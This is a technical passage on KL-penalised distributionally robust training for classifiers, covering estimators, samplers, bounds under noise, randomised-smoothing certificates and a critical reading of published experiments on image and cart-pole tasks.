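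The idea predates its use in penalised adversarial training. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) applied Blanchet and Glynn's estimator to adversaries that reweight training data, and the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the batch size.

### Convergence rates and their assumptions

Suppose the loss is convex in $\theta$ and changes with $\theta$ at a bounded rate. Wang and colleagues prove that the plain estimator comes within $\delta$ of the optimal training objective after about $\delta^{-3}$ draws and the multilevel estimator after about $\delta^{-2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Improving accuracy tenfold therefore requires about 1,000 times as many draws with the plain estimator and 100 times as many with the multilevel estimator.

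Two further assumptions limit how concentrated the worst case can be. The adversary's weights must stay within a fixed $\chi^2$ divergence $C$ of equal weights. The quantiles of the loss under the reference must change at a rate of at most $G$, which makes the bias at most $G\,2^{-L}$ plus any error in solving for the weights. For losses uniform on $[0,1]$, $G=1$. If the density of loss values falls to one millionth somewhere in their range, $G$ is a million, and getting $G\,2^{-L}$ below 0.01 requires $L=27$.

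Neural-network losses are not convex in $\theta$. For non-convex losses that are bounded, smooth and Lipschitz in $\theta$, Wang and colleagues prove that the multilevel method finds a point where the gradient is about $\delta$ in size after roughly $\delta^{-4}$ draws. Such a point need not be a good minimum. The result covers only the KL penalty, and ReLU networks violate its smoothness condition at their kinks.

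The rates describe how the required computation grows as $\delta$ shrinks with $\eta$ fixed. If the loss ranges over an interval of length $B$, the density ratio of the tilted distribution can approach $e^{B/\eta}$, and its $\chi^2$ divergence from the reference can reach about a quarter of that. At $B=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, $C$ may therefore have to be as large as 5,500. At a moderate $\eta$, the method avoids the hard inner maximisation of adversarial training, as Wang and colleagues intend. But $\psi$ approaches the highest loss as $\eta$ falls, so if the required computation stayed low for every $\eta$, an NP-hard maximisation would be easy.

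### Bisection for other divergences

For most divergences the weights have no closed form, so Wang and colleagues search for the multiplier $\mu$ from the earlier derivation. For a trial $\mu$, each draw's best density ratio can be computed from its own loss. The trial $\mu$ is too low if the ratios average more than one and too high if they average less. Each trial halves the interval that contains the solution, so reaching a precision of $\epsilon$ with $m$ draws takes about $m\log(1/\epsilon)$ operations.

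With the quadratic penalty, $\eta=0.1$ and the same four losses, the ratio is $(f_i-\mu)_+/0.1$. The search starts from the interval $[0.2,1.0]$, tries 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and reaches the solution $\mu=0.75$ on the fourth trial. The weights are 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0, so the adversary drops half the draws.

The starting interval in the published algorithm can exclude the solution for this penalty. The interval begins at the lowest loss, 0.2, but at $\eta=0.5$ the solution is $\mu=0.15$. The search then converges to 0.2, where the weights total 0.9 instead of 1. Starting at the lowest loss minus $\eta$ corrects this. Writing the quadratic penalty as $\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ also prevents the error, because this form gives the same divergence but has slope zero at $t=1$.

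### When the sample misses the worst case

Weights on $m$ draws can have a KL divergence of at most $\log m$ nats from equal weights, reached only when one draw has all the weight. For the 128 draws of Wang and colleagues' largest level, the limit is 4.85 nats. The sample cannot represent a tilted distribution whose KL divergence from the reference is much larger than that.

Suppose the loss is 1 on a region with one millionth of the ball's volume and 0 elsewhere, and $\eta=0.05$. The factor $e^{1/\eta}=e^{20}\approx4.9\times10^8$ more than offsets the region's small volume, so the tilted distribution puts 99.8 per cent of its mass there. Its divergence from the reference is 13.8 nats, and $\psi=0.309$. Only about one in 7,800 samples of 128 draws includes a point from the region. In the rest, every loss is 0, the weights are equal, and $\hat\psi_{128}=0$. When a draw does land in the region,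 it takes practically all the weight and $\hat\psi_{128}$ is 0.757, more than twice the true value.

*Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution by weighting draws from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. That is about 960,000 draws for the small region and fewer than four for the example with uniform losses, although an accurate estimate in the uniform example still takes more.

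How many more samples are needed depends on how one measures the error. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events and derives an error bound that falls only as the fourth root of the sample size. It also notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite, because KL averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones. A bounded loss keeps the mean squared error finite, but the $\chi^2$ divergence, which determines that error, always satisfies $e^{\mathrm{KL}}\le1+\chi^2$.

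The *effective sample size*, a diagnostic that needs no further loss evaluations, is roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) defines it as $m$ divided by the exponential of the weights' KL divergence from equal weights. For the four draws above, it is 3.4 at $\eta=0.5$ and 1.8 at $\eta=0.1$. The more common formula, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, gives 3.1 and 1.7. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects this formula with the $\chi^2$ divergence. A value close to 1 means that a single draw determines the gradient.

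The other diagnostic is how much $\hat\psi$ changes when $m$ doubles. To measure this, one can compare the estimate from the whole sample with the estimates from its two halves, and average the difference over many inputs. Once the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, the increase from the last doubling is about as large as the remaining bias. If the increases do not halve with each doubling, the sample is still too small.

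Both diagnostics depend only on the losses in the sample. The sample almost always misses the small region, and the diagnostics then give an effective sample size of 128 and no change on doubling, which are the best possible readings. A point attack can find a peak that the random draws missed, but it doesn't measure the peak's volume. If the region filled only a trillionth of the ball's volume, the loss there would still be 1, but the tilted distribution would put less than 0.1 per cent of its mass there.

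### Adversarial distributional training

When the worst case is too concentrated for random draws to find, the adversary has to use the model's gradients to search for regions of high loss. Dong and colleagues did this in 2020 by training a distribution of perturbations for each input, partly because defences can overfit to one attack. A CIFAR-10 image classifier trained on fast-gradient-sign perturbations correctly classified 79.86 per cent of images under that attack but only 0.12 per cent under projected gradient descent.

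Their objective rewards the entropy of the perturbation distribution with weight $\lambda$, which is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty from the uniform distribution with $\eta=\lambda$. If the adversary could use any distribution, the solution would be the tilted one. Dong and colleagues restrict the adversary to three families:

- The explicit family sets the change in each pixel to $\rho\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is Gaussian with its own mean and variance. For every training image, seven steps of gradient ascent adjust these means and variances, with five random draws per step.
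- The amortised family has the same form, but a second neural network, the generator, predicts the means and variances from the image, which avoids a separate search for each one.
- In the implicit family, the generator turns the image and a vector of random numbers directly into a perturbation.

Every distribution in the first two families has positive density throughout the interior of the ball because of the $\tanh$ formula, with or without an entropy bonus. The formula also makes the pixels independent, whereas they can be dependent under the tilted distribution. Suppose the loss is 1 when two pixels change in the same direction and 0 otherwise, and $\eta=0.1$. The tilted distribution splits nearly all its mass equally between "both up" and "both down". The best independent distribution puts nearly all its mass on one of the two, yet its score is only $\eta\log2\approx0.069$ lower. Maximising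 the score therefore does little to make a restricted adversary find every dangerous region.

The implicit family's generator receives 64 random numbers, according to the *Supplementary Material* by Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A network of this kind maps a 64-dimensional set onto a set with no volume in 3,072 dimensions, so the perturbations have no density and their KL divergence from the uniform distribution is infinite. Training avoids the infinite penalty because the entropy bound treats each output as a narrow Gaussian instead of a point.

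Dong and colleagues report that perturbations from the explicit family lie an average Euclidean distance of 1.95 apart, compared with 1.56 for repeated runs of projected gradient descent. At their CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, two independent uniform perturbations would lie only about 1.42 apart, and two random corners of the ball about 2.46. The learned perturbations must therefore lie mostly towards the edges of the allowed range, and their greater distance does not mean that the distribution is closer to uniform.

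The table compares the resulting models with ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD). In the rows for the strongest attack, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set.

| Accuracy (%) | PGD training | Explicit | Amortised | Implicit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 86.91 | 86.89 | 87.82 | 88.00 |
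| CIFAR-10, strongest attack | 48.26 | 50.56 | 50.04 | 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest attack | 24.49 | 27.13 | 26.87 | 26.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers), strongest attack | 73.38 | 75.55 | 75.00 | 74.13 |
| CIFAR-10, better-tuned training, 100-step PGD attack | 54.20 | 55.01 | 54.58 | 54.43 |

The last row matters most for judging the size of the effect. Against 100-step PGD, the explicit family's advantage fell from 2.3 percentage points in the first comparison to 0.8 when both methods used early stopping, a suitable weight decay and a larger network. More entropy improved robustness up to a point, after which a larger $\lambda$ reduced it. The explicit version took nearly five times as long to train as the PGD baseline, while the amortised and implicit versions trained nearly twice as fast.

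### Langevin and other Markov-chain samplers

Later work dropped the restricted families. Wang and colleagues used the exact tilted distribution in 2024 but approximated it with random draws. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, samples from the worst case directly by Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards higher density. The Sinkhorn problem has a Gaussian kernel as its reference, here with variance $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, and penalty weight $\eta=\lambda\varepsilon$. Each step of size $\tau$ replaces $z$ by

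$$z+\tau\Big(\frac{\nabla f(z)}{\lambda}-(z-x)\Big)+\sqrt{2\tau\varepsilon}\;\zeta,\qquad \zeta\sim N(0,I).$$

The first term in the bracket moves the point towards higher loss, the second pulls it back towards the original input, and the noise keeps it from settling. Without the noise, the update is gradient ascent and leads to a point attack.

A uniform ball needs a different walk because its density drops to zero at the edge. One choice is the Metropolis algorithm, which proposes a small symmetric random move, rejects it if it leaves the ball, and otherwise accepts it with probability $\min\big(1,e^{(f(z')-f(z))/\eta}\big)$. The walk's positions eventually follow the tilted distribution, but this can take a very long time. At $\eta=0.1$, the algorithm accepts a move that lowers the loss by 0.3 about one time in 20, and crossing a valley of depth 1 between two peaks has a relative probability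 of $e^{-10}$.

Wang's convergence theorem has the same difficulty. It depends on a log-Sobolev constant, which measures how quickly the walk's distribution stops depending on its starting point. For a loss with range $B$, the constant that Wang guarantees is $e^{-4B/\eta}/\varepsilon$, and the number of steps in the theorem grows as its inverse cube, hence as $e^{12B/\eta}$. Importance sampling needs at most about $e^{B/\eta}$ draws to pass the KL threshold. The Langevin bound covers the worst-case losses and may greatly overstate the steps needed for a typical one, but it gives no general proof that following gradients takes less computation than drawing at random. A large enough $\lambda$ makes $f(z)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z-x\|^2$ strongly concave, and the walk then converges quickly, but so does ordinary gradient ascent.

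Wang trains the model in two ways. The double-loop method runs a fresh walk before each update of $\theta$ and needs about $\delta^{-6}$ gradient evaluations to reach a gradient of size $\delta$. The single-loop method keeps a walk for every training input and advances a few of them by one step per update. The paper's introduction gives the single-loop rate as $\delta^{-4}$, but the theorem proves only $\delta^{-6}$ times the number of training inputs divided by the batch size. The theorem also assumes infinitely many simulated points per input.

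The paper's two-level formulation minimises the expected loss under the worst-case distribution, without the penalty. The gradient of that expected loss is the average of $\nabla_\theta f$ under the tilted distribution plus $1/\eta$ times the covariance of $f$ and $\nabla_\theta f$ under the same distribution. The algorithms use only the average, which is the gradient of $\psi$, so they minimise the intended penalised objective.

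On MNIST images of handwritten digits, the single-loop method gave lower error rates under point attacks than Wasserstein training at every attack strength Wang tried. The setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ worked best against small attacks and $\varepsilon=1$ against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon=0.01$ improved on the Wasserstein baseline, but at $\varepsilon=1$ accuracy on unperturbed images fell to 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. At that setting, the kernel alone adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel value.

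### Learned maps and flows

A Markov chain must be rerun for each new input and needs a gradient at every step. Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, train a neural network $T$ that perturbs an input in a single pass. They alternate between updating the model and updating $T$, and one variant limits how far the distribution may shift between updates so that $T$ can explore several peaks. On CIFAR-10 features, the trained networks provided good starting points for methods that then moved each sample individually.

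Their worked case uses a Wasserstein penalty, so each input still goes to one point. To approximate a tilted distribution, the map must also take random noise $\xi$ as an input. If $z=T(x,\xi)$ is invertible in $\xi$ and $\xi$ has density $p$, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$\log q_x(z)=\log p(\xi)-\log\Big|\det\frac{\partial T(x,\xi)}{\partial\xi}\Big| ,$$

and one can estimate the KL penalty from samples. Networks built to make this determinant easy to compute are called *normalizing flows*. Unlike Dong and colleagues' explicit family, a flow can represent dependence between pixels. Its score still falls short of $\psi$ by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,q^*)$, so a flow that finds only one of two equal, well-separated peaks again loses just $\eta\log2$.

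## Deciding whether the penalty suits the expected perturbation

Whether $\psi$ is worth minimising depends on the perturbations we expect the model to face. Wang and colleagues argue that their formulation is "well-suited for adversarial defense" when the data have a density after the attack, and they give added white noise as the example. Their reason is the spreading derived earlier. But even if the adversary's distribution resembles the expected noise, we cannot infer from that alone how a trained model will perform under that noise.

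### A bound for every perturbation distribution

Let $Q$ be the distribution of perturbed inputs that the model will actually meet around $x$. No distribution scores more than $\psi$ in the adversary's problem, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\ \le\ \psi(x)+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu).$$

By the variational identity, the right-hand side exceeds the left by exactly $\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,q^*)$. Averaging over the data gives the same inequality for a whole data set. Its divergence term does not depend on the model, so training on $\psi$ lowers the bound for every $Q$ at once.

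Noise drawn from the reference itself adds nothing to the bound. Noise with another shape adds $\eta$ for each nat of its divergence. A point attack has infinite divergence from a uniform reference, so the inequality gives no limit on its loss. For $f(z)=z$ on $[-1,1]$ with $\eta=0.1$:

| Perturbation | Mean loss | KL divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform on $[-1,1]$ | 0 | 0 | 0.700 |
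| Uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Uniform on $[0.8,1]$ | 0.9 | 2.303 | 0.931 |
| Uniform on $[0.9,1]$ | 0.95 | 2.996 | 1.000 |
| Uniform on $[0.98,1]$ | 0.99 | 4.605 | 1.161 |
| Point mass at 1 | 1 | infinite | none |

The highest loss on the interval is 1, so every row's mean loss is at most 1 even without a penalty. The penalised bound is below 1 when the divergence is less than $(1-0.700)/0.1\approx3.0$ nats. Noise that is uniform on part of the interval meets this condition if that part makes up more than 5 per cent of the interval.

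The bound also depends on $\eta$. For noise on $[0,1]$, its minimum is 0.630, at $\eta\approx0.38$. That is the highest mean loss that any distribution within $\log2$ nats of the reference can have. Someone who expects noise within $r$ nats of the reference can therefore choose $\eta$ by minimising $\psi+\eta r$.

Wang and colleagues place their condition on the data distribution after the attack, but the bound requires a condition on the distribution around each input. Shifting continuous data by a fixed vector, as in the earlier example, meets their condition, yet the distribution around each input has infinite divergence from the uniform reference.

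### Coverage

One meaning of "suits" is that the training objective bounds the average loss under white noise. Ordinary adversarial training also does this for any noise that stays within the ball, whether or not the noise has a density, because the average loss cannot exceed the highest loss. For example, if the coin-toss noise described earlier fits inside the ball, the highest loss bounds its average loss, while the penalised bound with a uniform reference is infinite.

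In practice nobody can compute either bound exactly for a large network, and a density in the worst case does not change that.

### Tightness

The penalised objective is arguably better suited to spread-out noise because its bound can be much lower. This can also change which model training selects. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.5 everywhere in the ball, and model B has a loss of 1 on one per cent of the ball and 0 elsewhere. Under uniform noise, B's mean loss is 0.01, one-fiftieth of A's. Ordinary adversarial training still selects A because its highest loss is 0.5, while B's is 1.

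For A, $\psi$ is 0.5 at every penalty weight. For B, it is

$$\eta\log\big(0.99+0.01\,e^{1/\eta}\big),$$

which is 0.181 at $\eta=0.2$. The penalised objective then chooses B, the better model for uniform noise and the worse one for point attacks. At $\eta=0.1$, however, $\psi$ for B is 0.540, and the penalised objective makes the same choice as ordinary adversarial training. The change comes at $\eta=0.5/\log99\approx0.109$. A density in the worst-case distribution is therefore not enough to make training favour the model that handles noise better. The penalty must also be heavy enough.

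### Resemblance

The worst-case distribution and uniform noise both have densities on the ball, but white noise ignores the loss and the worst case follows it. The two become alike only as $\eta$ grows. For large $\eta$,

$$\psi\approx\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\nu(f)}{2\eta},$$

so the objective approaches the mean loss under the reference. If that mean is what one wants to minimise, training on the noise is the direct method. It needs only one draw per step for an unbiased gradient. The variance term is useful to someone who also wants to discourage occasional high losses, or who is unsure of the noise's exact shape.

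The right $\eta$ depends on how much the loss varies under the reference distribution. For a linear loss with slope $\|g\|=5$ in $d=3072$ dimensions and a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5, a point attack can raise the loss by 2.5, but under uniform noise the loss has a standard deviation of only $2.5/\sqrt{3074}\approx0.045$. At $\eta=0.1$, the penalised adversary raises the expected loss by about 0.02. Its worst-case distribution is therefore close to uniform noise, although the same $\eta$ gave a strongly tilted density in one dimension. To achieve half the point attack's increase, the adversary would need $\eta\approx0.0012$.

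Wang and colleagues derive two related limits for small $\rho$ and $\eta$. If $\rho/\eta$ grows without limit, their objective approaches ordinary training plus $\rho$ times the average norm of the loss gradient, which is also the first-order effect of a point attack. If $\rho/\eta$ goes to zero, the added term under KL is

$$\frac{\rho^2}{2\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_b(\nabla f(x)\cdot b)\big],$$

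with $b$ uniform on the unit ball. For a Euclidean ball the variance is $\|\nabla f(x)\|^2/(d+2)$. In the 3,072-dimensional example $\rho/\eta$ is 5, which might suggest a strong adversary, but the factor $1/(d+2)$ keeps the objective near the noise limit.

### Noise of the wrong size

White noise can have a very large KL divergence from the reference even when both have densities. Uniform noise on a ball of radius $\rho/2$ has a divergence of $d\log2$ nats from uniform noise on the ball of radius $\rho$, whatever the norm. For a small colour image with $d=3072$, this is about 2,130 nats, which adds 213 to the bound at $\eta=0.1$. If the smaller ball instead has radius $0.99\rho$, the divergence is 31 nats, which adds 3.1.

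The inner ball of radius $0.99\rho$ contains only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of the volume, so the losses there have almost no effect on an average over the reference. This KL bound does not assume that a network behaves similarly under noise of slightly different sizes, though a real network probably does. By contrast, the highest loss in the ball bounds the mean loss at every smaller noise level with no added term.

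One remedy is to build the uncertainty about the size of the noise into the reference. If the reference is an equal mixture of $k$ noise distributions, its density is at least $1/k$ times that of any component, so noise from any component has a divergence of at most $\log k$ nats from the mixture. With Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, a 1 per cent error in the standard deviation gives a divergence of about 0.3 nats. About 82 components spaced 2 per cent apart cover a fivefold range of standard deviations. Every noise level in that range is then within about 1 per cent of a component, and so within 5 nats of the mixture. If the reference were a single Gaussian at the top of the range, noise at the bottom would have a divergence of nearly 3,500 nats.

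Digital images raise a related problem because stored pixels take one of 256 values, so no perturbation of a stored image has a density. If a uniform distribution over the allowed pixel values replaces the continuous reference, even a point attack has a finite divergence. With a maximum-norm radius of 8/255, each pixel has 17 allowed values if it is at least 8 levels from either end of its range. A point attack on 3,072 such pixels has a divergence of $3072\log17\approx8{,}700$ nats. At $\eta=0.1$ the resulting bound is $\psi+870$, which is too large to be useful.

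### Gaussian noise and shifts

Gaussian noise can fall outside any ball, so its KL divergence from a uniform reference distribution on a ball is infinite. Truncating the noise to the ball makes the divergence finite, but it may still be large. With $d=3072$ and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel value, fewer than one draw in ten billion has a length above 15. Noise truncated at that radius still has a divergence of about 240 nats from the uniform distribution on the ball, because most of the ball's volume is farther from the centre than a typical draw.

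A Gaussian reference $\nu=N(x,\sigma^2I)$ avoids both problems. Gaussian noise with the same variance then has zero divergence, and the bound is $\psi$ computed with this reference. If the noise also has a systematic shift $a$, its distribution is $N(x+a,\sigma^2I)$, and the log density ratio is

$$\log\frac{Q(z)}{\nu(z)}=\frac{2a\cdot(z-x)-\|a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under $Q$ the average of $z-x$ is $a$, so

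$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\nu)=\frac{\|a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.25$ by a distance of 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats in any number of dimensions. With a Gaussian reference, the KL penalty therefore restricts errors in the noise's mean much less than errors in its variance.

The length here is Euclidean. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a shift of length 1.74 and a divergence of 24 nats, although a maximum-norm attacker needs a radius of only 8/255 to make the same change. Hayes (2020), in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees*, finds that certificates based on added noise have a similar limitation, because the radius they can guarantee in an $\ell_p$ norm shrinks towards zero as $p$ increases.

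### When the model adds the noise

A point attack has infinite divergence from a Gaussian reference too. But suppose the model adds fresh Gaussian noise to every input before making a prediction. An attacker who sends $x+a$ can no longer choose the exact point at which the model computes its loss. That point has distribution $N(x+a,\sigma^2I)$, so the expected loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}[f(x+a+\varepsilon)]\ \le\ \psi(x)+\frac{\eta\,\|a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

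Now the point attack has a finite bound because the defender supplies the density. The attacker may know the model and the noise distribution but must choose $a$ before the noise is drawn.

*Randomised smoothing* uses the same fact to guarantee a classifier's predictions. A smoothed classifier returns the class that an ordinary base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses Rényi divergences, a family of which KL is a limiting case, to derive a radius within which no shift can change the most likely class.

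The KL version follows from the penalised bound. Suppose there are two classes and the base classifier gives the correct one for 99 per cent of noisy copies of $x$. Let $f$ be 1 for incorrect answers and 0 for correct ones. Then $\psi$ is the same as for model B, so it equals 0.540 at $\eta=0.1$. For a shift of length 0.5 with $\sigma=0.25$, the bound on the error probability is $0.540+0.2=0.740$. The lowest bound over all penalty weights is 0.581, at $\eta\approx0.203$, which is still above one half and so does not rule out a change in the majority answer.

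Minimising over $\eta$ gives the largest error probability $q$ whose two-outcome KL divergence from the original error probability $p$ is at most $\|a\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The majority can change only when $q$ reaches one half, so the prediction is safe for every shift with

$$\|a\|<\sigma\sqrt{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}.$$

At $p=0.01$ and $\sigma=0.25$, this radius is 0.449. Choosing the best Rényi divergence, as Li and colleagues do, increases it to 0.477.

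The exact answer is larger. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the correct class has probability $p_A=1-p$ under the noise, its probability after a shift is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|a\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. In this example the error probability after a shift of length 0.5 is at most 0.372, and the certified radius is 0.582. If nothing is known about the base classifier beyond its class probabilities at $x$, no larger radius is possible.

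The KL bound is looser because it allows every distribution within 2 nats of the reference. One such distribution raises the weight of the cases the classifier gets wrong from 1 per cent to 58 per cent. A shift of length 0.5 can raise the error probability to at most 37.2 per cent, which happens when the classifier is wrong on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $a$.

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses total variation distance to bound how much a shift can increase the error of a classifier that adds Gaussian noise. For shifts of up to 0.5, the increase is at most $2\Phi(1)-1\approx0.683$. Here that gives an error bound of 0.693, which is looser than the best KL bound.

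Among the divergences Hayes compares, KL ranks below $\chi^2$ at every probability and below squared Hellinger distance at most probabilities. But the table gives the KL divergence between Gaussians of variance $\sigma^2$ as $\|a\|^2/\sigma^2$, which is twice the correct value. This makes the KL radius too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$. In the example, it is 0.318 instead of 0.449. With the correct value and two classes, the KL radius equals the $\chi^2$ radius and is always at least as large as the squared Hellinger radius, which is 0.358 in the example.

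*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* extends the divergence approach to other smoothing distributions. Rose and Oprea (2026) restate its main theorem in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*: a property holds for every distribution within given divergence limits exactly when a convex optimisation problem has a non-negative value. With a single KL limit, that problem is the minimisation over $\eta$ used above. Rose and Oprea also explain that most divergences give loose certificates, while *hockey-stick divergences* recover the exact ones. Apart from a constant, the hockey-stick divergence of order $\beta$ is the largest value of $Q(A)-\beta\,\nu(A)$ over all events $A$. For two shifted Gaussians, the maximising event is again everything on one side of a flat boundary.

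Looser divergences are still useful when the noise has many parts. Rose and Oprea certify training procedures that resample the training set and add noise to its features and labels. They value Rényi divergences because these combine easily across independent parts. *CRFL* (2021) applies the KL certificate to noise added to a model's parameters to protect against backdoor attacks in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model.

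For ordinary Gaussian smoothing, the exact certificate is better. It doesn't require training against $\psi$, though the base classifier must stay accurate under noise. With $\sigma=0.25$, Cohen and colleagues certify 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs as correctly classified for every shift of length up to 0.5, and the smoothed classifier is right on 67 per cent of unperturbed photographs. For shifts of length up to 3, the best noise level they tried is $\sigma=1$, which lowers the certified share to 12 per cent and the accuracy on unperturbed photographs to 44 per cent.

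None of these certificates applies to a model that is trained with noise but predicts without it. Li and colleagues note that earlier work proposed adding Gaussian noise during training as a defence against adversarial attacks and that later work found this ineffective. Their own guarantee depends on the noise added at prediction.

The choice of method therefore depends on what one expects the perturbation to be and whether the model may add noise of its own:

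| Expected perturbation | Divergence from a suitable reference | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from a known distribution | Zero | Train on that noise |
| Noise of uncertain shape, near a known distribution | A few nats | KL penalty, with $\eta$ chosen to minimise $\psi+\eta r$ |
| Noise of uncertain size | A few nats from a mixture of sizes; often hundreds from a single size | KL penalty with the mixture as reference |
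| Any perturbation within a ball, including point attacks | May be infinite | Ordinary adversarial training |
| Point attack of limited Euclidean length, where the model may add noise | $\lVert a\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ | Gaussian smoothing with the exact certificate |

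## Testing a trained model with noise and with point attacks

The practical evidence for the KL penalty comes mainly from image classifiers. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers in four ways and tested each with random noise and point attacks. They also report two smaller experiments, on balancing a pole and on setting prices.

### Image classifiers

The models classified small greyscale images from three collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and cursive Japanese characters (Kuzushiji-MNIST). All used the same network, with three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer. One model was trained on unperturbed images. Two others were trained on point attacks, one using a single gradient step to find them and the other using 15 smaller steps. The fourth was trained on the KL-penalised objective, using the multilevel estimator with at most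 128 random draws per step. Training lasted 30 passes through the data, and every robust method used $\rho=0.45$.

Wang and colleagues set the penalty weight to $\eta=2\rho=0.9$. They fixed the ratio of $\eta$ to $\rho$ because this places the objective between the two small-radius limits described earlier.

Wang and colleagues tested each model with uniform noise and with a 15-step projected-gradient attack, in both Euclidean and maximum-norm balls, and plotted the error rate against the size of the perturbation. They reported that all the models did worse as the perturbations grew, but that the penalised model had consistently lower error than the other three, most clearly at large perturbations.

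### What the comparison leaves open

None of the four models was trained on plain uniform noise. The penalised method approaches such training as $\eta$ grows, so training on noise could explain its lower error under noise even if the tilt contributed nothing.

At $\eta=0.9$ the tilt is probably slight. Two perturbations of an image whose losses differ by 0.1 have weights that differ by only 12 per cent. The earlier calculation for a linear loss in 3,072 dimensions points the same way, and it can be repeated at the size of these images. For a linear loss with slope 5 on a 784-pixel image, a point attack within a Euclidean radius of 0.45 raises the loss by 2.25, while the penalised adversary raises the expected loss by 0.007. In a maximum-norm ball of the same radius, with the slope spread evenly over the pixels, the increases are 63 and 1.9. In both cases the penalised adversary's increase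 is at most 3 per cent of the point attack's, though a real network is not linear over so large a ball.

Noise training would not normally explain a lower error under point attacks, but the radius may have put the baselines at a disadvantage. If 0.45 is a maximum-norm radius and pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn white into 0.55 and black into 0.45, which leaves a tenth of the original contrast. A network trained on such images may learn little. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robustness to random perturbations, uses a radius of 0.3 for adversarial training on MNIST and goes up to 0.45 only in tests with noise. If 0.45 is instead a Euclidean radius, it is small, and the tests with large perturbations go well beyond what the baselines were trained for.

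The attack is also fairly weak by current standards. It takes 15 steps of size 0.1. If that size is Euclidean length, the attack can move an image by at most 1.5, even when the test allows a larger radius. A low error at larger radii could then mean that the attack did not reach them.

### Cart-pole and pricing

In the cart-pole task, a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Wang and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and updates each estimate from the values in the next state. Their robust version treats $-Q$ as a loss and replaces its value at the next state by

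$$\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[e^{-Q(\hat s,a)/\eta}\big],$$

where $\hat s$ is uniform on a maximum-norm ball around that state. This is the soft worst-case loss with states in place of images. They trained both versions with the original physics and then changed the pole or the gravity:

| Environment | Ordinary Q-learning | Robust Q-learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 469 ± 19 | 487 ± 9 |
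| Pole twice as heavy | 188 ± 29 | 394 ± 12 |
| Pole half as long | 356 ± 29 | 443 ± 10 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 271 ± 21 | 418 ± 14 |

Higher scores are better, and the error bars come from ten independent trials. The gains under changed physics are large compared with the error bars, but there is again no comparison with plain noise. With a very large $\eta$, the robust update would average $Q$ over nearby states, which could help by itself because what the program learns in one state would also inform its estimates for nearby ones. A heavier pole is also a lasting change to the environment, not white noise or a point attack on the input.

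In the pricing experiment, the price depends on ten pieces of information about the market. With $\rho=0.45$ and $\eta=0.9$ again, the penalised method earned more than the unpenalised robust method at every sample size, over 50 trials. The unpenalised method mostly did worse than ordinary training. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of its inner maximisation, which they approximated with a single gradient step. The result therefore supports using the penalty to avoid a hard optimisation problem, at least in ten dimensions, where random draws cover a ball far better than in 784.

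### Noise and attacks of the same length

The noise tests and the attack tests in the image experiment use the same scale of perturbation sizes, but a perturbation of a given size is far more dangerous in an attack. Early work measured this difference. Suppose an image lies at distance $r$ from a flat decision boundary. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation of length $r$. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary, so a random perturbation needs a length of order $r\sqrt d$, where $\sqrt d$ is 28 for an image of 784 pixels.

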